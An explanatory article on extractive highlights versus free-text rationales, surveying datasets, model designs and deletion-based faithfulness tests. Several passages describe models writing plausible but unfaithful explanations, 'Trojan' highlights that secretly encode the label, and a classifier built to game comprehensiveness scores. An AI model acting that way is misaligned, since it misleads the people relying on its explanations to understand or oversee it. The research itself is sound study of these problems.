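# Extractive and free-text rationales: how they differ and why free-text explanations are harder to evaluate

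## What the two kinds of rationale are

A rationale explains why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, such as why it rated a review as negative or chose one answer over the others. Rationales for text models take two main forms. An extractive rationale, or highlight, is a subset of the input's words or sentences, marked as the reason for the output. A free-text rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, which can include words that are not in the input. When a language model is prompted to explain its own answer, researchers often call the result a self-explanation, whichever form it takes.

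If a model marks four words of its input as the reason for its answer, a tester can check that explanation by deleting the words and seeing whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on a free-text rationale, because the model writes the explanation itself and it was never part of the input.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them into highlights, free text and a smaller third class, structured explanations. Structured explanations are also written in natural language, but under constraints, such as a fixed set of inference rules. In WorldTree, a collection of elementary-school science questions, each explanation links an average of 6.3 single-sentence facts through the words they share. One reason for such constraints is that people word free-text explanations very differently. According to *Formal Proofs as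 Structured Explanations* (2023), this makes automatic scoring unreliable, so researchers end up comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

### The same item, explained both ways

Two datasets that recur throughout the research on this subject contain both forms for the same items. The larger, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), is built on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral".

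Camburu and colleagues showed each pair and its label to 6,325 crowd workers, who highlighted the words they considered essential and then wrote an explanation of the label using those words. The explanation had to include at least half of the highlighted words, with the same spelling. It also had to include words that the worker had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues held that a correct explanation needs to state a link between the keywords. Much of the difference between the two kinds of rationale is that a free-text explanation can state this link, while highlighted words alone cannot.

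Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a pair of sentences about a dog. The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the label is contradiction. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The track and the yard come from the sentences, but the annotator supplied the knowledge that one is seldom found inside the other.

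The second dataset is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. It adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. Version 1.0 covers 8,560 questions with three answer choices each, and version 1.11 covers 10,962 questions with five. Here too, the workers saw the correct answer. They highlighted words in the question and wrote a short explanation. The data files in Salesforce's *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset* label the highlighted words "selected" and the written explanation "open-ended".

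One of the questions is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the free-text explanation for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A highlight can only repeat part of the question, and no combination of its words expresses the idea that people who eat together are generally enjoying themselves.

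Both datasets contain errors. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%. CoS-E had looser checks, with one annotator per question. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that 529 different items in version 1.11 have the same explanation, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", probably written by a single annotator. Even with better quality control, both datasets would contain only people's explanations of why a label is correct. The annotators had no way of knowing why a given model chose that label.

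### What each form can express

A highlight shows where the evidence is, but how well it explains anything depends on how much the reader can fill in unaided. In an e-SNLI pair from *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the premise has five children playing soccer, the hypothesis has ten children playing, and the human highlight is "five" and "ten" (GPT-4 Turbo picked "children" and "ten"). Almost any reader can fill in the rest from the human highlight. In the example of the dog on the race track, the reader also needs to know something about yards.

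Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LITEX* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people do not typically wear the two together, the other that people do not wear tank tops in Alaska. Annotators can also highlight different words but give essentially the same explanation.

Hong and colleagues sorted the free-text explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning. Six kinds rely only on the text. For example, an explanation may depend on whether two phrases refer to the same person, on a logical conflict, or on the premise not mentioning something in the hypothesis. The other two kinds draw on knowledge of the world, either plain facts (fire is hot) or norms and customs. Three people justified the same label for each item, and in 61.2% of the items their explanations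 fell into more than one kind.

That figure probably overstates how often people reason differently. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%, and Camburu and colleagues had noticed that workers explaining entailment pairs often gave only one of several required arguments. Two annotators may therefore have written down different parts of the same reasoning. Still, the sweatshirt example shows that people can mark the same words for different reasons.

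Absence is even harder to highlight. Another e-SNLI premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing", and the label is neutral. The explanation, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", is about what the premise leaves out. The e-SNLI rules for neutral pairs allowed marks only in the hypothesis, but marking "mother" and "daughter" there does not show that the premise fails to support those words. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only the free text justifies a neutral label. They find the same problem in a dataset for detecting personal attacks, where the label "no attack" is justified because the text contains nothing offensive, and there is no word to mark for that.

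Free text can carry more information than highlights, and an experiment by Rajani and colleagues gives some indication of how much more. They trained BERT, a language model, to answer CommonsenseQA questions, and it reached 63.8% accuracy from the questions and choices alone. Accuracy rose to 70.0% when they also supplied the human highlights in training and testing, and to 89.8% when they supplied the human free-text explanations instead. The highlighted words were already in the question, so they could only direct the model to the useful part of it. But the gap doesn't measure added knowledge alone, because the annotators knew the right answer and 58% of the explanations in version 1.0 contain it. Even so, explanations that shared no word with any answer choice still gave better results than training without explanations.

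So the choice of form depends on the task. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, associate highlights with information-extraction tasks, where part of the input is enough to predict the label. Examples include judging the sentiment of a film review and checking a claim against a document. They argue that highlights "necessarily fall short" for commonsense questions and natural language inference, because the justification includes a step or a fact that the input does not contain. In the hamburger example, they count at least one missing step. Examples within the same dataset can also differ. The children playing soccer and the child in the swing both come from e-SNLI, but a highlight works well for one and badly for the other.

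### Where the terms come from

The word "rationale" was first used in this field for text that human annotators had highlighted. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to train a classifier of film reviews on fewer examples. They had annotators highlight words and phrases that gave someone a reason to see the film or avoid it, and called these passages rationales. They then trained the classifier to be less confident about a review when a highlighted passage was removed. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

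In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) had the model do the highlighting instead of a person. Without seeing any human rationales during training, the model learned to select short, coherent pieces of the input that were enough to make nearly the same prediction as the full input. Lei and colleagues called these pieces "extractive (as opposed to abstractive) rationales". For a beer review that gave five stars for looks, the rationale was the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Free-text explanations became a large-scale research subject with e-SNLI in 2018 and CoS-E in 2019.

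For an input of *n* words, a highlight is a sequence of *n* zeros and ones, with a one for each word that belongs to the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use this definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, but they argue against calling a highlight a rationale, partly because the word "rationale" already refers to several different concepts. They also object that it suggests human intention, which "highlight" does not, so readers may credit the model with a purpose in choosing those words that its actual workings do not support.

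The term "rationale" has no settled usage. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still treats "rationale extraction" as the standard name of the task. Fayyaz and colleagues define rationales as words taken from the input, but also mention "free-form" rationales when surveying earlier work. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the word for both forms and treat it as a synonym of "explanation". Free-text rationales are also called "natural language explanations" and "free-form explanations".

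### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale represents the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people, and researchers often measure it by how closely a model's highlight matches a human one.

A rationale can be faithful or plausible without being both. Camburu and colleagues describe a classifier, from earlier work by other researchers, that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy but relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A highlight of those three words would be faithful, but nobody would accept it as a reason for calling a text Christian. Suppose someone attached a text generator to the same classifier and trained the generator on explanations written by people. It might well produce a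 fluent sentence about the religious views in the document, which would be plausible but unrelated to how the classifier reached its decision.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on evaluating explanations, uses this sort of generator as its example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. It also describes a case where confusing plausibility with faithfulness would do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

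The same paper argues that it is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is, for a given model and task or a given range of inputs, than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it departs from what the model did.

### Before the answer or after it

A language model can write its explanation after it has answered, or it can write out its reasoning first and then answer. Reasoning written before the answer is now called a chain of thought. The two kinds of text can look identical, but only a chain of thought is written early enough for the model to use it in producing the answer.

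Rajani and colleagues tried both orders with an early GPT model. In one version, which they called "reasoning", the model received the question and the answer choices, followed by "commonsense says", and continued the text. In the other, which they called "rationalization", the input also contained the answer, followed by "because". They wrote that rationalization cannot count as commonsense reasoning, since the model already has the answer when it starts to explain.

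A model that writes its explanation before its answer may still have chosen the answer first. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it is odd to give a reason before deciding what it is a reason for, and that a model trained to explain first must implicitly predict the label in order to explain it. If so, a chain of thought may also justify a choice the model has, in effect, already made.

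## How models produce each kind, and what that guarantees

A model can choose its answer before it produces a rationale, whether the rationale is highlighted text or written reasoning. How far to trust a rationale therefore depends less on its form than on how the model produced it, and especially on whether the model had to derive its answer from the rationale. Some systems that produce highlights require this, but most systems that write free text let the model reach its answer without using the rationale.

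### Selecting words, then predicting

In a select-then-predict model, one network (the selector) reads the whole input, picks some of its words, and blanks out the rest. A second network (the predictor) gives the answer from the selected words. No other word can reach the predictor directly.

The beer-review model of Lei and colleagues has two parts, a selector and a predictor. During training, the selector gives each word a probability and uses those probabilities to draw a random highlight, and the predictor estimates the star rating from the highlighted words alone. The training loss is the squared error of the rating, plus a penalty for each selected word and another for each switch between selected and unselected words. The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. A review of average length, 145 words, has 2 to the power of 145 possible highlights. Training can't try them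 all, so it samples a few per review and adjusts the selector towards those with a low loss.

A small test set had labels for which sentences describe a beer's appearance, smell and so on. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the model selected fell in the right sentences, although it had never received those labels. A comparison model that used attention weights (the weight a network gives each word as it reads) reached 80.6%. The selector's close match with the labels is evidence of plausibility, because it mostly picks words from the sentences a person would consult.

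The random sampling makes training erratic. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained a version of this model five times on single sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. Its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally. The model also tended to select either the whole text or nothing. Their own method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

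1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score each word's importance to it, for example from its attention weights.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

On full-length film reviews, the new classifier scored 0.94 using 30% of the words, while a classifier given the full text scored 0.95. The gap was larger on the single sentences, where the scores were 0.81 and 0.90. Those sentences average 17 words, so a 20% extract is about three words long.

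Jain and colleagues call these highlights faithful by construction. Each highlight explains the new classifier, which received no other text, so it is faithful even if the importance scores in step 1 misrepresent the first classifier. They acknowledge that the method does not show why it selected those words or how the new classifier used them. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) add in *REFER* that the selected words were enough for the prediction, but the discarded words might have been enough too.

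### Decisions hidden in the selector

The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector receives the whole text, so it could make the prediction itself and signal it to the predictor through the words it selects.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case, which they call a Trojan explanation. Suppose the selector marks words near the beginning of reviews it classifies as positive and words near the end of reviews it classifies as negative. The predictor could learn to use the position of the marked words, regardless of their meaning. The highlight would still be the only text the predictor received, but it would mislead anyone who read the words as reasons for the prediction.

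To test whether real highlights carry this kind of signal, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the pattern of zeros and ones alone. On news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%, it predicted 41.4% of decisions correctly for Lei and colleagues' model and 35.4% for FRESH. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the figures were 69.1% and 54.2%. Simple counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features also predicted the decisions better when taken from the highlighted text than from the full text.

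Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the predictors used the signal. Some of the signal may have an innocent cause, since positive and negative reviews could have their telling phrases in different places. But the results show that the answer can leak through which words are chosen, and the training method does not prevent this.

Their other case doesn't involve a code. A model wrongly classifies the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative. Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed" is, and that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", which reliably produces the same answer. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii"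 would change the prediction, even though "Iran" isn't in the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg call this "predict-select-predict", since the select-then-predict model now makes a prediction before it selects the highlight.

These models also tend to be less accurate. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison, FRESH made 90% more errors than a full-text classifier on single sentences from film reviews, but no more on a reading-comprehension dataset. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) attribute the usual loss of accuracy to hiding most of the input from the predictor.

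Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then finds a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same answer, which is checked by running the predictor on the highlight. The predictor must therefore work on fragments, so they also train it on randomly highlighted inputs. Accuracy cannot fall below that of the predictor on full text, and the selector cannot influence the decision because it has already been made. Although much easier to defend, the resulting claim is weaker, because the highlighted words support the decision but may not be all that the predictor relied on.

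### Highlights from scores and from prompts

An attribution method also starts from a model that has processed the whole input, and scores each word by its influence on the output. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), lists several ways to compute these scores. One is to delete or replace a word and measure how the output changes. Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a word's internal representation. A third, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one input.

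Someone has to set a threshold, such as the top 20% of words, to turn scores into a highlight. A different threshold gives a different rationale, so Chan and colleagues average their results over five thresholds from 1% to 50%. The scores also only estimate what influenced the model, so there is no guarantee like the one for select-then-predict.

Newer methods cannot guarantee a faithful highlight by design, so they try to achieve one through optimisation. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* describes a method that searches for the best highlight for each input to a trained classifier. It blends each word with a blank token to a varying degree, adjusting the blend until the retained text points strongly to the predicted class and the removed text does not. Penalties favour short, connected passages. Chan and colleagues instead train the classifier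 itself so that its confidence falls when the top-scoring words are removed and holds up when only those words remain. Both methods optimise much the same quantities that deletion tests measure, so a good result on those tests is partly built in.

A list of separate words may also not show how the words relate to each other. In Sun's example from a fact-checking dataset, the important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but these do not show how the claim and the evidence match up. Some methods therefore score pairs of words, or pairs of phrases such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

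A language model can write out its highlights as text. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained Google's T5 model to give its answer followed by phrases from the input, which a program then located in the text. The program discarded any phrase it could not find, but this was rare. A general-purpose model can do the same when prompted, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the example of the children playing soccer. Testers can delete the listed words from the input, as they can with any highlight. But the model generates the list the same way it generates free text, so nothing guarantees that the listed words influenced its answer.

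### Free text from two models or from one

Systems that write free-text rationales differ in the information each step receives. In the table, *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *z* the explanation. The strict pipeline comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues, and the other designs follow Sun's classification.

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | *y* from *x*; then *z* from *x* and *y* |
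| Explain, then predict | *z* from *x*; then *y* from *x* and *z* |
| Strict pipeline | *z* from *x*; then *y* from *z*, without *x* |
| Joint model | *y* and *z* from *x*, in one model |

Only the strict pipeline offers a guarantee like that of select-then-predict, because the model that answers never receives the original input. In both methods, the model that produces the explanation may already have made the decision, but free text gives it far more ways to pass that decision on than selecting words from the input does. The pipeline also assumes that an explanation makes sense without the question it explains, which often isn't true of free text.

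In the looser explain-then-predict design, the answering model also receives the input, so it can ignore the explanation. A model can ignore its chain of thought for the same reason.

WT5, by Narang and colleagues, is the standard example of a joint model. To get an explanation, they put the word "explain" before the input. Given a film review that complains about the acting, the model learns to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". It needs only training examples in this format, not a special architecture.

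WT5 uses the same parameters for the answer and the explanation, but this does not guarantee that both come from the same reasoning. The model writes one word at a time and gives the answer first, so it can then use the input again to produce an explanation that fits that answer. Training rewards the model for matching a human explanation of the correct label, and does not penalize an explanation that suits the label but has nothing to do with how the model chose that label.

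This could happen in natural language inference, for example. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini cite earlier work finding that words such as "friends" are common in SNLI's neutral hypotheses. A model could therefore answer "neutral" from that one word, without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. It could then write a sensible explanation of what the premise doesn't mention, because it has learned from thousands of human explanations that do the same.

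Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a large enough model can learn to answer and to explain without drawing on shared information. Some of Narang and colleagues' results suggest that the two abilities are at least partly separable. When they removed most of the explanations from the e-SNLI training data, WT5's accuracy stayed about the same while its explanations gradually drifted away from the human ones. The model could also explain answers on a related dataset for which it had received no explanations, and raters judged 82% of those explanations correct. Narang and colleagues warned that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

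Models no longer need special training to write free-text explanations. A user can ask a general-purpose model for an answer and then ask why. The model writes far better explanations than WT5 did, but the answer is still already in the text when the explanation begins. Better writing makes an explanation more plausible but doesn't by itself connect it to the cause of the answer.

### Pipeline against joint model

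The joint model has the weaker guarantee, but it may write more informative explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the two designs using T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model that is tiny by present standards. They trained a separate "reader" model to predict the correct answer from human-written explanations alone (plus the answer choices, for CoS-E), then gave it explanations from each system. The table shows the percentage of questions the reader answered correctly.

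| Dataset | Human-written | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 90.52 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 62.00 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 53.15 | 45.45 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the gap to the pipeline's first model, which receives no answers in training and has to infer which answer it is explaining. This is easier on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples and only three labels. CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 training examples and almost as many different answer options, so the first model has little chance to learn how each answer is explained.

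The joint model's lead is not evidence that its explanations are more faithful. The reader's score depends on the correct answer, which may differ from the model's. The joint model also writes its answer first, so its explanation may just repeat the answer, as many human explanations in CoS-E do.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a reader that received both the question and the explanation, and compared its accuracy with that of a model that received only the question. On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations raised accuracy by 21.26 points, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6.21 points and the pipeline's lowered it by 12.11. The reader was trained on human explanations, which were written to support the right answer, so it probably relied too much on bad explanations.

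### Tying free text to highlights

Several systems try to combine the checkability of a highlight with the expressiveness of free text. RExC, from Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, has five steps:

1. Select a highlight from the input.
2. Pass the highlighted words to a separate language model that supplies commonsense facts about them.
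3. Select the most relevant facts.
4. Write a free-text explanation from those facts.
5. Predict the answer from the explanation.

For a CoS-E question with the answer "listen to music", the highlight includes "boredom" and one of the facts is "music alleviates boredom". RExC's explanation is "Music can alleviate boredom when you are alone at home", while WT5's is only "People listen to music".

In this pipeline, the explanation writer and the final predictor both also receive the original input, so either can use information outside the highlight. The predictor receives the network's internal representation of the explanation instead of its words, and that representation may carry information that a person reading the explanation would never see.

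Majumder and colleagues asked people whether explanations of correct answers justified those answers. On CoS-E, the raters gave a plain "yes" to 74.3% of RExC's explanations, 53.9% of WT5's and 74.5% of the human ones. Without the highlighting step, RExC's figure dropped to 45.2%, but its accuracy on the questions fell only from 83.6% to 81.4%, so highlighting improved the explanations' ratings much more than the answers.

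The evidence on faithfulness is also stronger for the highlights than for the free text. When Majumder and colleagues removed the highlighted words from e-SNLI and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 11 when they removed randomly chosen words. They had no such test for the free text. RExC did pass Wiegreffe and colleagues' checks of whether answers and explanations respond to the same changes in the input, but Majumder and colleagues point out that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

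*Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) describes a later system, G-TEx, which starts from an attribution method. G-TEx arranges the highlighted words or phrases in a graph and feeds the graph into the language model through an extra layer while the model learns to write explanations. On three reasoning datasets, its explanations were less redundant, closer to human ones, and more faithful by the tests used. Highlights that pair words or phrases worked best on tasks that require comparing parts of the input, and single-word highlights worked best on other tasks.

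The main faithfulness test for G-TEx inserts a word that changes the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions that word. G-TEx directs explanations towards influential words, so it should do well on this test even if the explanations reveal little about how those words led to the answer. Sun, who worked on G-TEx, later developed CLUE, which needs no retraining. CLUE uses pairs of phrases to steer a model into explaining its uncertainty about a factual claim by pointing to evidence that agrees or conflicts.

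Both systems depend on accurate highlights. In another study in the thesis, Sun tested highlights on models that answer from supplied documents. Highlights that scored well for faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the documents. If a highlight misses what the model relied on, an explanation written from it will probably miss it too, and will read just as smoothly.

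## Deletion tests for highlighted text: sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A tester can check a highlight by deleting either the marked words or everything else. If the marked words mattered, the model's confidence in its answer should fall when they are deleted and stay high when only they remain. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) standardized these two tests.

### The two formulas

Write *x* for the input, *r* for the highlighted words and *m* for the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then:

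comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near zero. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because its name suggests that higher is better. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words that supposedly explain the model's answer made the model more confident in it.

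An invented film review reads, "The plot drags, but the acting is wonderful and I left smiling." Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table gives scores for three possible highlights, and all its numbers are invented.

| Highlight | *m*(*x* without *r*) | *m*(*r*) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "smiling" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
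| "wonderful" | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| "plot", "acting" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

"Wonderful" and "smiling" together do well on both tests. "Wonderful" alone is nearly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is low because "smiling" is still in the text and supports the same answer. "Plot" and "acting" fail both tests.

Some later work reverses the sufficiency scale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the difference from 1, so a score of 0.05 in ERASER becomes 0.95 on their scale.

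An attribution method needs a cut-off to produce a highlight, so DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a 200-word review, that means deleting the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. Suppose these deletions lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.89, 0.80, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30, respectively. The drops add up to 1.41. The formula also includes a step with nothing deleted, so the average is 1.41 divided by six, or 0.235.

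Averaged scores look low even for a good ranking because the early steps remove so little text. Inputs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so the top 5% is less than one token. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers choose different steps and measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points, and Sun counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring probabilities.

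### ERASER's design and results

ERASER combines seven existing datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each label. The inputs range from e-SNLI's sentence pairs to clinical trial reports averaging 4,761 tokens. Two of the datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, also contain free-text explanations, but DeYoung and colleagues left those explanations out because the benchmark was about extractive rationales.

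They did not run the deletion tests on select-then-predict models, which they regarded as faithful by construction. They ran them on classifiers that read the whole text, with three attribution methods and a random ranking for comparison. These are the results for film reviews, where all four rankings explain the same classifier:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human highlights |
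|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME scored best on both deletion tests, although its agreement with human highlights was barely above random. Attention agreed best with human highlights but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. These results illustrate the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, though LIME's lead over attention in sufficiency was only 0.004. LIME's lead was much wider on e-SNLI, where its comprehensiveness was 0.437 and attention's was 0.105. Attention's sufficiency on e-SNLI was 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487.

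LIME has a built-in advantage in deletion tests because it also relies on running the model on altered inputs. A different measure could favour a different method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists deletion as one of several inequivalent ways to measure faithfulness. Another checks whether a method's word scores add up to the change in the model's output between a baseline input and the real one, and some methods pass automatically by design.

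The tests also need a model that does the task well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the classifier's F1 score was only 0.471, and comprehensiveness was between 0.000 and 0.028 for every ranking, so the measure could hardly distinguish good highlights from random ones. DeYoung and colleagues offered their measures as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

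### Unnatural inputs

Both formulas require a rationale that is part of the input, which rules out free text, and a model that the tester can run again. Their most doubtful assumption is that the model treats a shortened text much as it treats a normal one. Without its highlight, the invented review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is and I left". A classifier's confidence might fall because the evidence is gone, or because the text is unlike those it was trained on.

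Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in images. They replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the pictures had therefore survived, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the altered pictures being unlike those it was trained on.

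*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises the same objection for text. Evaluations usually remove words or replace them with a fixed value, and both methods can produce inputs unlike the training data. Text classifiers may still cope better with a few missing words than image classifiers do with 90% of an image removed.

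Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They gave an ordinary classifier a detector trained to recognise whether a text was complete, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. The classifier handled complete texts as usual. The system assigned full confidence to the predicted answer when given only the highlight, and zero confidence when the highlight was removed.

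On film reviews with attention-based highlights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for complete reviews. With the trick, even random highlights scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Such a classifier would have to be built deliberately, but the experiment shows that a model's score can change greatly without any change in how it handles real reviews. This is a particular concern for systems trained to score well on these tests, such as the one by Chan and colleagues, because they could improve their scores partly by learning to treat fragments differently.

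Scores can also mislead when nobody is gaming them. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained classifiers on reviews from one source and tested them on reviews from others. They expected faithfulness scores to fall on the unfamiliar text, but the scores often rose. The table shows normalized comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, with highlights chosen by DeepLift (an attribution method) and at random.

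| Test data | DeepLift | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.23 | 0.19 |

DeepLift beats random highlights by 0.04 in every row. Scores are higher on film reviews probably because the classifier is more sensitive to missing words there, since random highlights gained just as much. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by how far it beats a random baseline. In another of their pairings, which used two kinds of Amazon product, attention and DeepLift both scored below random.

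### Retraining, and what it costs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"). An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the dataset, and the tester replaces the top-ranked share in both the training and the test images. The tester then trains new classifiers from scratch on the altered images. Because these classifiers have been trained on images with blank areas, a fall in their accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information.

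They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing informative ones. On real images, three widely used attribution methods seemed to work without retraining but did no better than a random ranking with it.

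Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each, or 2,700 training runs, which is hardly practical for a large language model. DeYoung and colleagues describe their averaged scores as similar in concept to ROAR, except that they reuse the existing model.

Retraining also produces a different model, and Hsia and colleagues object that this is no longer the one anybody wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy falls, the missing inputs were very likely informative to the original model as well. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on "wonderful", and most reviews containing "wonderful" also contain "smiling". A new classifier trained without "wonderful" could learn to use "smiling" instead and lose almost no accuracy,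 even though the highlight correctly identified the word the original classifier used.

Retrained models can learn from new clues too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels may reveal the answer, much as the positions of highlighted words can in select-then-predict models. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias", where results depend partly on how blurred an attribution map is.

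A less demanding approach is to train the original model on masked inputs. As Hsia and colleagues describe it, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* recommends adding randomly masked copies of each example to the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such training in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effect of masking the input and that the model's training covered that kind of masking. By this standard, a deletion test on a model without such training isn't valid evidence, whatever the score.

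EVAL-X judges highlights with a separate model trained on randomly masked text, so masked inputs are familiar to it, but its scores can still mislead. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible EVAL-X scores with highlights that merely encoded the predicted label, which is the problem EVAL-X was meant to detect.

### When human highlights fail the tests

Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human highlights, which are the usual standard for judging a model's highlights. They used six datasets and four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The human highlights often scored poorly, and individual examples show several different causes.

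Redundant evidence is one reason that low comprehensiveness does not prove the model ignored the highlighted words. A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator had marked only one. The marked words alone were enough for the model to keep its answer, but removing them changed its confidence by just 0.001 because the other attack was still there. The same thing happens with "wonderful" in the invented review.

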